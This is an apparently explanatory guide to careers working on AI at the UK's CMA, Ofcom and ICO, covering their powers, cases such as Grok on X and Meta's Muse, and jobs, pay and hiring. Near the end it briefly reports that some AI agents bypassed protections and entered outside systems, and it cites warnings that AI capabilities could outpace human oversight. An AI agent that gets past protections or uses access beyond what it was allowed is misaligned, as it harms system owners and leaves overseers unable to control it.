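# Working on AI at UK Regulators: the CMA, Ofcom and the ICO

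## Why existing regulators oversee AI in the UK, and what powers they have

The United Kingdom has no dedicated artificial intelligence (AI) regulator. Regulators that Parliament set up for other purposes apply the law they already enforce to the companies that build and sell AI systems. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers telecoms, broadcasting, post and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, online safety. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection. It is now taking the name Information Commission, though most people still call it the ICO. All three have staff who work on AI.

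Writers on career choice use three terms to judge a route like this one. Neglectedness is how few people or resources a line of work has compared with what it could put to good use. Leverage is how much one person's work in a post changes what AI companies do. The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, for instance if the next-best candidate had taken the job. Legal powers mostly affect leverage, because a company has more reason to listen to an official whose employer can fine it.

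### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper (a document that sets out planned policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against both a new AI regulator and a general AI statute. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own remits:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
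- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision made with AI and get it put right

The reasoning was that the risk from AI depends on how it is used. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop needs different rules from a similar one that helps diagnose patients, and the regulator that knows each field is best placed to write them.

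The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them, but no government has legislated for one. AI companies are therefore bound by older law, most of it technology-neutral, meaning that it sets duties or outcomes without naming a technology and so applies to AI without amendment. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that a company's legal responsibilities are the same whether it uses AI or linear regression (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In a written answer the month before, he had listed data protection, competition, equality and copyright law among the rules that already apply (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

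*AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, identifies a weakness in relying on existing regulators. Foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that companies adapt to many uses, cut across every regulator's remit. The paper adds that this matters less if regulators mainly promote AI than if they mainly police it.

### Government policy in December 2026

Labour came to power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It has not introduced them, though Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the government to keep its promise. Labour's first change came instead in its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published almost two years after the white paper. The plan left the regulators in charge but encouraged them to promote AI innovation in their sectors, whereas the Conservatives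 had envisaged enforcement. In January 2026 two secretaries of state, Kendall and Kyle (2026), wrote to regulators in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asking them to keep growth at the heart of their operations.

The regulators have followed the government's lead, at least in their published plans. In its strategic approach to AI for 2026/27, written at the government's request, Ofcom (2026) describes "a bias against intervention" and a willingness to step in promptly where it must.

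By the autumn the government's concern had shifted to the most capable AI systems, but its plans for legislation had not changed. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning the development of artificial superintelligence in the UK. The government declined to support it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee chair that ministers were still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and were ruling nothing out.

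Burnham wrote to the Liaison Committee, the Commons committee that questions prime ministers, on 30 November 2026, in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), and gave oral evidence to it the same day. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches the ability to improve itself without human direction. Self, in *Burnham* (2026), reported the four "guardrails" on which he wants countries to agree:

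- people keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He wants the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to produce an international compact on AI, and the government is prioritising that agreement over any dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

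So the 2023 settlement remains in place, more by default than through a new decision. Campaigners are impatient with this. On 1 December, a group of organisations and experts complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that ministers had missed a 14 November deadline to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report on AI. Someone who joins a regulator in early 2027 should still expect to work mainly with current statutes.

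The departments around the regulators have changed more than the law. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which used to lead on AI. Under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office. Online safety, telecoms and media, which make up most of Ofcom's remit, went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Department for Business and Trade, the CMA's sponsor, became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The plan does not mention data protection policy, the ICO's field. Older job adverts and guidance will name departments that no longer exist.

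### Why "sectoral" is a loose label

Only one of the three regulators, Ofcom, fits the word "sectoral" well, though lawyers and ministers often use it to describe the British approach, in contrast to the EU's single AI Act. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, described Ofcom as a sectoral regulator in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the committee that day that the ICO is a "whole-economy regulator". The CMA is like the ICO in this respect, because competition and consumer law apply in nearly every market.

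The regulators' remits differ in how far up the AI supply chain they reach. Malcolm told the committee that the ICO's remit covers any point in the chain where someone processes personal data, from training a model to running a health app on a phone. The CMA can look at a chip supplier, a cloud contract or a chatbot subscription. According to Breeze, Ofcom's powers over AI apply "at the deployment and use-case level", and only in the sectors Parliament has given it.

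| | CMA | Ofcom | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main statutes** | Competition Act 1998; Enterprise Act 2002; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Online Safety Act 2023; Communications Act 2003 | UK GDPR; Data Protection Act 2018; Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
| **Part of AI covered** | Any stage, where the issue is market power, a merger or the treatment of consumers | Deployment and use in online and communications services | Any stage that involves personal data |
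| **Power to demand information** | Documents, data, interviews, searches of premises | Documents, data, interviews, audits, demonstrations of algorithms | Documents, data, audits; now also technical reports and interviews |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (Online Safety Act) | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
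| **Power to change conduct** | Directions to end a breach; blocking or unwinding mergers; conduct rules for firms with strategic market status | Orders to fix a breach; through the courts, cutting off a service's payments, advertising or UK access | Notices to change or stop the processing of personal data |

The fixed sums matter because many AI companies have small revenues. The CMA could fine a start-up with a worldwide turnover of £20 million at most £2 million for a competition breach, while Ofcom could in principle fine it £18 million and the ICO £17.5 million. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum is £1 billion at the CMA and Ofcom and £400 million at the ICO. A regulator has to justify any fine as proportionate.

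The CMA's newest and most distinctive power comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity, and a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Designation lasts five years. During that time the CMA can set conduct requirements for that firm, for example on fair terms for business users, without first proving that it broke the law. The CMA can also make the firm run a specified test or demonstration, which helps it find out how a ranking system or an AI feature behaves. Most AI developers are too small to qualify, so this power mainly affects the largest firms that build or distribute AI.

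Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers search services, pornography sites and services where users see each other's content. A chatbot that fits none of these categories falls outside the Act, and Narayan conceded in February that this left a potential gap. Ministers sought power to close it through the Crime and Policing Bill, which is now an Act. In June, Ofcom was preparing for the secondary legislation that would give it the new duties. It also expects to become responsible for data centres under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

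The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO new investigative powers. It can now require a company to commission a technical report from an approved expert, and it can compel witnesses, including current and former staff, to answer questions. Malcolm told the committee that the power over witnesses was a first for the ICO and similar to one Ofcom already held. This power could be very useful for investigating AI, because much of what a regulator wants to know about a training run, such as which data went in and which filters the engineers tried, may not be recorded in any document that an ordinary information request would turn up.

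Even when the ICO has the facts, it must decide how existing rights apply to AI systems, because the statute does not settle this. For example, people have a right to have their data deleted, but developers cannot simply delete what a trained model learned from one person's records. Malcolm suggested that regulators would need to decide which blocks, safeguards and filters give effect to the right instead.

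### No approval before release

AI products, unlike medicines, do not need a licence before they go on sale. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of the witnesses could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. Malcolm replied that the ICO has no such regime and "no veto as such". The chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave the same answer for her own body. Ofcom said in its June strategy that firms in its sectors may deploy AI without asking it first, provided they are confident they can do so responsibly. The CMA can stop a merger, but it does not license products either.

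In most areas, regulators check compliance after release, Narayan said, but there are partial exceptions. A company that plans high-risk processing of personal data may have to consult the ICO beforehand. Asked which regulators could block a deployment, Narayan pointed to the 2025 Act's conditions for automated decision-making, which a company must meet before it lets a system make decisions about people. He also described a separate criminal liability for developers whose models can create child sexual abuse material.

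A regulator that acts after the fact can still influence what companies do beforehand, because they plan around the risk of a penalty. Malcolm called early work with developers and engineers one of the most effective things the ICO does. He may well be right, but he was describing his own organisation and gave no measure of the effect. The pace of the technology also weakens his claim. Breeze called it Ofcom's biggest challenge, and a product may change several times during an investigation like Ofcom's into the Grok chatbot on X.

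### AISI and the DRCF

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, tests leading AI models with the developers' cooperation, often before their public release. It has been part of the Cabinet Office since the July changes. A 2025 ministerial letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, gave it a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and in building up evidence for policymakers. AISI has no enforcement powers, so it cannot fine developers or order them to hold a model back.

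This division of labour leaves a gap around the danger that most worries the Prime Minister. On 29 November, AISI's directors warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Parliament did not write data protection, online safety or competition law with that danger in mind. The ICO could act if a dangerous model also misused personal data, and Ofcom could act if it caused harm on a regulated service, but in each case the danger itself would be legally irrelevant.

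AISI's findings reach the regulators. Narayan told the committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom. Ofcom also worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief communications companies after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had caused alarm.

The regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body whose members are the CMA, Ofcom, the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services. The forum runs joint research, looks for conflicts between its members' rules and publishes shared positions. It has no enforcement powers, and each regulator acts under its own law.

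AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, show why the regulators work together. An agent that shops for someone handles personal data, may steer its user towards a favoured seller and may make payments, so a single purchase could concern the ICO, the CMA and the FCA. In October 2025 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of these three regulators and Ofcom, asked businesses what made the rules for such agents hard to follow. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators plan to work together as more people use them.

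## How the three regulators have used their powers on AI companies

Most of the changes that the CMA, Ofcom and the ICO have won from AI companies came from talks, before any formal finding that a company had broken the law. Each case below begins with the first concern and ends with the company's response.

### The CMA: from foundation models to Muse

The CMA identified foundation models in a 2022 scan of important future technologies, and on 4 May 2023, just over a month after the white paper, it opened a review of the market for them. The review was a study and involved no accusations of wrongdoing. Staff gathered information from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others, and read published research. They left copyright, online safety, data protection and security out of scope.

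The report appeared on 18 September 2023. Its main competition worry was that a handful of firms could use foundation models to gain or entrench market power, and then charge high prices or offer worse products. On the consumer side, the CMA feared false information and AI-enabled fraud. In the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, it listed seven principles:

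- accountability: developers and deployers answer for what their models tell consumers
- access: firms can keep getting key inputs without needless restrictions
- diversity: open and closed business models both survive
- choice: businesses have enough options to decide how they use models
- flexibility: businesses can switch models or use several at once
- fair dealing: no anti-competitive bundling, tying or favouring of a firm's own products
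- transparency: people and businesses know the risks and limits of what models produce

After more talks in the UK, the US and elsewhere, the CMA confirmed a final set of six principles on 11 April 2024, merging flexibility into choice, according to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023). It had also become more worried and now described three risks to competition: firms controlling inputs such as computing power might restrict rivals' access to them, firms already strong in consumer or business markets might steer customers towards their own models, and partnerships between the biggest players might reinforce their existing power. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies.

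Nobody had to follow the principles, so the CMA turned to merger law to deal with the partnerships. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the businesses are large enough in the UK. That test stopped four of the five AI partnerships it examined:

| Deal | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Outside merger law: no material influence |
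| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Within merger law, but cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger law: businesses too small in the UK |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger law: no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger law: influence since 2019, but no later step up to control |

The CMA usefully established that it can treat a deal as a merger even when one company doesn't buy the other. It did so after Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. But the CMA required no changes to any of the five deals, and took about 15 months to decide that it could not review the OpenAI partnership.

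The SMS regime avoids this problem because it depends on a firm's market power and doesn't require a merger. The CMA used it on Google's general search service in October 2025. That designation covered the AI summaries at the top of search results but not the Gemini assistant. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in business software. Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into that software, and in 2023 the CMA had cited Office 365 Copilot as an example of the rapid adoption of foundation models.

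The CMA has not yet decided whether to designate Microsoft. On 2 December it published the responses to its consultation and confirmed in its *Proposed decision* (2026) that it must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. Designation alone would not change Microsoft's conduct, because the CMA has to consult on each rule it wants to impose. If the first rules come in 2027, that will be about four years after the CMA began reviewing foundation models.

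Consumer law worked much faster. Meta told the CMA that it planned to launch Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK, and they spent several weeks discussing the terms and conditions. Meta changed the terms before the launch on 24 November 2026. In *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, the CMA (2026) said the changes made the terms fairer for consumers. It did not say which clauses Meta had changed, so outsiders cannot judge how large the concession was.

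The CMA was more specific about what it expects from any company selling such an agent. The supplier should:

- explain the agent's risks and limits when people sign up
- show people what follows from giving it more access or more freedom to act
- make it easy for them to stay in control
- avoid surprises in the terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong

Much of this resembles the accountability and transparency principles of 2023, but it is now legally enforceable. The CMA is still talking to Meta and says it will review how Muse works in practice. It has also set up a form for users to report problems.

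The four members of the DRCF wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the AI minister on 16 November, eight days before the launch. According to the DRCF (2026), the letter gave an update on their joint work on personal AI agents and set out what they expect from firms that sell them. Meta also made a voluntary monitoring commitment to the ICO, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026).

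### Ofcom: Grok on X, and Grok on its own

In the first days of 2026, people were using the Grok account on X to make and share undressed images of real people, including sexualised images of children. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting UK users. X replied on time. Ofcom reviewed the evidence over the weekend and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*).

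Three days later, and ten days after the first contact, Ofcom reported that X said it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. The investigation concerned X's systems and did not depend on any single image. Ofcom asked whether X had assessed the risk before changing its service, taken suitable steps to keep illegal images away from UK users, and removed them quickly once it knew about them.

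Ofcom had also been considering a case against xAI, which offers Grok as a separate service outside X. On 3 February it explained why it could not investigate that service for creating illegal images. A chatbot is entirely outside the Online Safety Act if all of the following are true:

- users can interact only with the chatbot, and not with each other
- the chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases to answer
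- it cannot generate pornographic content

A chatbot that fails one of these tests is still only partly regulated. Ofcom (2026), in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act*, said that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally out of scope unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. X has duties over an illegal Grok image that someone posts on X, but the illegal-content duties do not apply if Grok makes the same image in a private session on its own app. The rules on age checks do cover pornography that a service generates itself, so Ofcom could still consider whether standalone Grok kept children away from it. In February, Ofcom was deciding whether to open a case on that point.

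Parliament has since started to close the gap. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, but the offence applies to the person who makes or requests the image and gives Ofcom no new power over the chatbot's provider. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers go further through regulations, but the limits that Ofcom described in February remain until ministers make them and the new duties take effect. Those duties would be unlikely to apply to what standalone Grok did in January.

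In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expects the original regime to be fully implemented by mid-2027. Anyone joining Ofcom's online safety teams before then would enforce some duties while colleagues were still bringing others into force.

Ofcom has narrowed its case against X to concentrate on illegal content. While examining X's protections for children, Ofcom found that some accounts without a verified adult age could still see pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. The fault arose only under specific conditions and had little to do with the Grok reports that started the case, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom then set aside X's duties to protect children without deciding whether X had broken them. Ofcom gave this account in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, and promised another update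 before the end of the year.

At that point the investigation was nine months old, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out how a company appears to have broken the law. If it does, X must have a chance to respond before any final decision or fine. Ofcom said in February that such investigations typically take months. It has reason to be careful, because X could challenge a badly run process in court.

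Smaller companies have faced quicker penalties. By January 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines under the Act. One fine was against an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Ofcom fined the site for lacking robust age checks, which is much simpler to judge than whether a platform the size of X managed its risks well enough.

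### The ICO: Meta's pause and the ten developers

The ICO's best-known intervention on AI training began in June 2024, after Meta told people in the UK that it would train its AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. The ICO asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused, as it did in the EU after a similar request from the Irish regulator.

The pause lasted about three months. In September 2024 Meta announced it would go ahead with training on public posts by UK adults, after making its objection form simpler and easier to find. Meta did not have to ask for consent, so people who wanted their posts left out still had to object. The ICO said it had not approved the plan and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law. The ICO's intervention improved the notice and the opt-out but left the training largely as Meta had planned it.

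The ICO counts this kind of work as a success. Its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), published in January, attributed changes at Meta, Microsoft and LinkedIn to the ICO's engagement and said that the UK's estimated 18 million AI users would benefit. That figure is a weak measure of what the ICO achieved, because it counts every AI user in the UK, not just those who read a clearer notice or used an objection form.

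While dealing with individual companies, the ICO also consulted through 2024 on what the law requires of generative AI. It received more than 200 responses and published its positions that December in *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). The hardest question concerned web scraping, the automatic copying of large parts of the internet. The ICO concluded that developers who scrape personal data for training can realistically rely only on the legal basis of "legitimate interests". To use it, a company must have a proper purpose, show that it needs the data, and show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. A developer will struggle to show the last of these if people don't know it holds their data. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, reported a serious lack of transparency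 about training data across the industry.

In June 2025, the ICO launched an AI and biometrics strategy, promising closer scrutiny of foundation models and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. A law firm's summary on Mondaq, *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*, pointed to questions the 2024 response had left open, including how much developers must tell people whose data came from a third party.

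The ICO began supervising foundation model developers directly that year. It picked 11 companies after weighing how much of the UK market each one held, how likely each was to break the law and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The commitments included clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher testing of safeguards, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). This is the ICO's broadest result so far, though the announcement grouped changes already made with promises, and a promise of clearer information demands little of a developer. The ICO says it is monitoring progress.

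xAI was the eleventh company. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening formal investigations into X and xAI on 3 February, the day Ofcom explained the limits of its own powers. The ICO is examining both how the companies developed Grok and how they deployed it. It wants to know whether they used personal data lawfully and whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Data protection law has no exception for a private conversation between one user and a chatbot, so the ICO can investigate the standalone service where Ofcom could not. Its investigation was still running in October.

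The supervision programme also showed that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law. The ICO cannot solve this problem alone and is raising it with the government, as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. One difficulty is that the law prohibits using sensitive personal data, such as information about people's health, religion or politics, unless one of a short list of conditions applies. Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* that none of these conditions fits model training neatly, yet anyone who scrapes the web at scale is likely to collect such data. The EU's data protection board has proposed in draft guidelines that the ban might sometimes not apply to data collected unintentionally, if the developer meets certain conditions.

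A strict regulator could order developers to stop training, but the ICO describes its approach as pragmatic and proportionate. This approach may be the only workable one while the law and the technology fit together so badly. However, it means the ICO is negotiating improvements with companies whose basic method may not be fully lawful.

The ICO's statutory code is also late. The ICO has published guidance on AI and automated decisions. At the start of the year, Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* expected the code in 2026, but it was still forthcoming in October. By then the ICO had turned to AI agents, after reports that some had bypassed protections and entered outside systems. It made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and opened a call for evidence that closed on 20 November. It will use the responses in new guidance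 and the code.

### Comparing the three

The companies acted quickly when a regulator asked for something limited, such as fairer terms or a block on one kind of image. Formal decisions have been much slower, and several were impossible because the CMA could not review most of the partnerships and Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok for illegal images. The ICO had the widest remit of the three, but the rules it was applying fit AI training poorly. It is hard to know how much credit the regulators deserve for the changes companies made. X was under heavy public pressure in January, the Irish regulator had made a similar request of Meta in 2024, and most of the evidence about the Muse talks comes from the CMA itself. Ofcom probably has the strongest claim to credit, since X acted within days of its deadline and before the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.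 None of these cases yet shows what a large AI developer would do if a UK regulator demanded something expensive, such as retraining a model. The Microsoft decision in February and the two Grok investigations are most likely to show how far the regulators will go.

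## The jobs, who gets them and what they involve

Most people who work on AI at the CMA, Ofcom or the ICO prepare advice, and someone more senior decides what to do with it. The jobs differ in what the advice is about and how often it concerns a particular company. Several need no technical background.

### What staff produce and who decides

Policy staff draft guidance, codes of practice and consultation papers. Ofcom's *Technology Policy Manager* leads parts of its online safety policy, in a fixed-term post that was open to applicants in March 2026. The ICO's *Principal Policy Adviser* analyses new data protection questions. Senior officials decide what to publish. Under the Online Safety Act, a code of practice must also go through ministers and Parliament, which takes time, but the finished code can affect every company it covers.

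The staff who deal most directly with AI companies work in supervision and enforcement. In February 2026 the ICO was hiring two managers for this work. The *Group Manager* for digital firms leads the supervision of the largest technology companies and tries to change how they use personal data, including in AI. The other manager runs the online safety team and the ICO's relationship with Ofcom. Both run their teams with a lot of autonomy, but on big questions they make recommendations and brief the Commissioner, the chief executive and the executive team. The ICO wanted people who could lead a team and interpret legislation, and treated data protection experience as a bonus.

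Technologists support these teams. Ofcom's *Senior Technologist* helps colleagues judge whether a platform's systems meet the rules and whether a proposed rule is technically feasible. The CMA's *Senior Technology Adviser* (2025) works on cases such as the one about Privacy Sandbox, Google's plan to replace tracking cookies in Chrome, and explains the technology to lawyers and economists.

Economists assess whether a company has market power and what a merger or a new rule would do to competition. Ofcom's *Principal Economist* joins a group of about 120 economists, data analysts and finance experts. The CMA has also recruited from strategy consulting, investment banking and venture capital, and said in *Driving business and investor insight across our work* (2025) that it wanted people who could explain how AI companies make money and raise funds. Lawyers, such as the ICO's *Principal Lawyer*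 for data privacy advice, tell colleagues what the statutes allow. Economists and lawyers do not usually make the final decision, but a regulator would struggle to defend a decision in court if they did not support it.

Many data scientists and engineers at the regulators build internal tools and never examine an AI company, so adverts for these jobs are worth reading closely. The ICO's *Principal Data Scientist* (2025) looks for ways to use AI inside the ICO. The CMA's *Lead Data Scientist* both analyses evidence for cases and builds internal tools. Such tools can affect companies too. For example, the CMA has an AI agent that goes through websites as a customer would, checking for breaches of consumer law such as fees that appear only at the checkout. With its help, the CMA opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred others, according to the DRCF (2026).

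Horizon scanning means looking for technologies that will cause or solve problems in a few years. Ofcom's *Senior AI/ML Technology Advisor* does this alongside research, which ranges from literature reviews to experiments. The advisor also builds demonstrations that show non-technical colleagues how fast AI is improving. Ofcom has a laboratory for testing online safety technology. Its staff measured how far common watermarks could be removed from AI-generated images. Research like this affects companies only when colleagues use it. For example, Ofcom used its deepfake research in a draft code on fraudulent advertising.

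Innovation advisers help companies before they launch a product. The ICO answers questions from start-ups and runs a "sandbox", in which companies can develop a product with its support. Ofcom has spoken to more than 60 entrepreneurs, start-ups and other businesses about their difficulties with its rules. The adviser gives an answer or guidance, and the company decides whether to go ahead.

### A fellow's account of the ICO

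A former postdoctoral research fellow in AI at the ICO described the daily work in Manchester Digital's *Working for a regulator like the ICO*. In one typical task, the fellow read the technical report behind a company's data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out the risks of a planned use of personal data. The fellow then wrote a briefing for the team handling the assessment, covering the risks and whether the company's safeguards were good enough. On other days the fellow worked out how the law applied to an obscure technology, or ran workshops for software engineers and data protection officers, who often thought about the same problem very differently.

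The main project was a framework for auditing AI. The fellow wrote detailed guidance on AI and data protection, and worked with the audit and investigations teams on tools and procedures for those teams to use. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the work quickly shifted to contact tracing apps and AI tools for predicting outbreaks.

The account is enthusiastic and mentions few drawbacks. It also predates the boom in generative AI and the ICO's supervision of foundation model developers, so a similar job today would probably involve more contact with large AI companies. But the core skill seems unchanged, since nearly all the recent technical job adverts list the ability to explain AI to people who don't work on it.

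### How many technical staff there are

Ofcom has the clearest staffing figures. Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. He did not say whether the 60 were part of the 100. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) gives a narrower count of 27 people in data science and data analyst roles in July 2026, so many of the AI experts must have other job titles. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) puts its total staff at 1,643 in March 2025.

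Comparable totals are hard to find for the CMA's data and technology directorate and for the ICO's technologists. The CMA's data science and engineering team has about twenty people, but the directorate also includes AI specialists, behavioural scientists and digital forensics staff. In early 2026 the ICO advertised for someone to lead its AI department, but the advert, *Head of AI (Regulatory Policy and Supervision)*, does not give the department's size. A few months earlier the ICO was hiring two AI specialists at the level below, according to its advert *Principal Technology Advisor*.

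The CMA as a whole shrank from the equivalent of 1,130 full-time staff in March 2025 to 1,001 a year later, mostly because of a voluntary exit scheme (CMA, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*, 2026). By July the total was 957 (CMA, *workforce management information July 2026*, 2026). *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk* (Menon, 2026) reports that the unit that enforces the SMS regime had lost 16% of its staff since the start of 2025. The cuts have affected morale. In the 2025 staff survey, the CMA scored 57% for engagement, against a civil service average of 65%, although 89% of its staff said they were interested in their work.

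### Pay, and how it compares with AISI

Technical specialists at the CMA and the ICO mostly start on £55,000 to £65,000. The CMA's *Lead Data Scientist* was on a scale from £61,575 to £69,238, and its *Lead Data Engineer*, who also manages other engineers, was on a slightly higher scale.

Ofcom often leaves salaries out of its adverts. Its AI adviser and its technologist are Senior Associates, a grade that Ofcom equates roughly with the civil service range from senior executive officer to Grade 7. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) gives average salaries in March 2025 of £60,245 for Senior Associates and £92,045 for Principals, the next grade up. Ofcom raised pay by 3% in 2026. These averages are only a rough guide for specialists. A listing on Diversity Jobs Group's *Principal, Online Safety Product* shows that in March 2026 Ofcom offered a legal adviser at the lower Associate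 grade £64,000 to £74,000, compared with an average of £39,369 for all Associates a year earlier.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff far more than the CMA does. The *Research Engineer* job that AISI advertised in June 2026, on its societal impacts team, is a reasonable match for the CMA's data scientist job, since both involve Python and applied data work. The table uses AISI's Level 5, where the base salary is closest to the CMA's.

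| Post | Pay | Location | Main experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA Lead Data Scientist, November 2025 | £61,575–£69,238 | Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh, London, Manchester | Leading data science projects; Python or R |
| CMA Lead Data Engineer, March 2026 | £63,800–£71,550 | Hybrid | Running data systems in the cloud; leading engineers |
| Ofcom Senior AI/ML Technology Advisor, December 2025 | Not given (grade average £60,245) | Six locations | Expertise in at least one area of AI; assessing AI systems |
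| ICO Principal Technology Advisor – AI, September 2025 | £55,591–£62,974 | Manchester area, London, Edinburgh, Cardiff, Belfast | Extensive knowledge of machine learning; research |
| ICO Group Manager, February 2026 | £57,815–£65,021, plus 10% allowance | As above | Leading teams; interpreting legislation |
| ICO Head of AI, March 2026 | £72,146–£81,952 | As above | Setting up and managing an AI or data science team |
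| AI Security Institute Research Engineer, Level 5, June 2026 | £105,000–£115,000 | London, with some other offices | Python; data, machine learning or web engineering |

The CMA's scale starts at £61,575, almost the same as AISI's Level 5 base salary of £61,620, but AISI adds a technical allowance of £43,380 to £53,380. The CMA has also paid a digital allowance, which was at most £4,750 for a *Data Scientist* post in early 2025. People new to the civil service normally start at the bottom of the CMA's scale, so for them the gap is more than £43,000 a year before any digital allowance.

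Pensions do little to close this gap, because AISI's employer contribution is also about 29% of base salary. They matter more to someone choosing between regulators. The CMA and the ICO contribute about 29% to a civil service pension that pays a defined benefit, whereas Ofcom's *Benefits and Wellbeing* lists an employer contribution of 8%, rising to 12% for Principals. A job at Ofcom with a slightly higher salary could therefore be worth less overall.

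### Ways in

The regulators hire mainly through open competition. Applicants for the CMA's data scientist post had to send a CV and a personal statement of up to 1,250 words showing how they met each requirement. Those who got through took a coding and data science test, then had a panel interview of 45 to 60 minutes. The CMA planned to finish the whole process within about a month. For the engineering post, it first sifted applications on only three "lead criteria", so candidates short of space would do well to give most of it to those. The CMA may also keep good candidates on a reserve list for up to a year.

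The ICO asked for a CV and, for its 2026 management posts, a cover letter of up to 1,000 words. It sometimes closes adverts early if many people apply. It guarantees an interview to disabled and ethnic minority candidates who declare their status and meet the minimum criteria. Ofcom's adverts tend to close at one minute past midnight, so the last full day to apply is the day before the stated date.

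People at the start of their careers have fewer openings. The CMA had 26 graduates on a three-year scheme in 2025–26, and 23 apprentices that March. The graduates rotate through the CMA's frontline work, so the scheme does not guarantee a job on AI. The ICO also has an early careers scheme.

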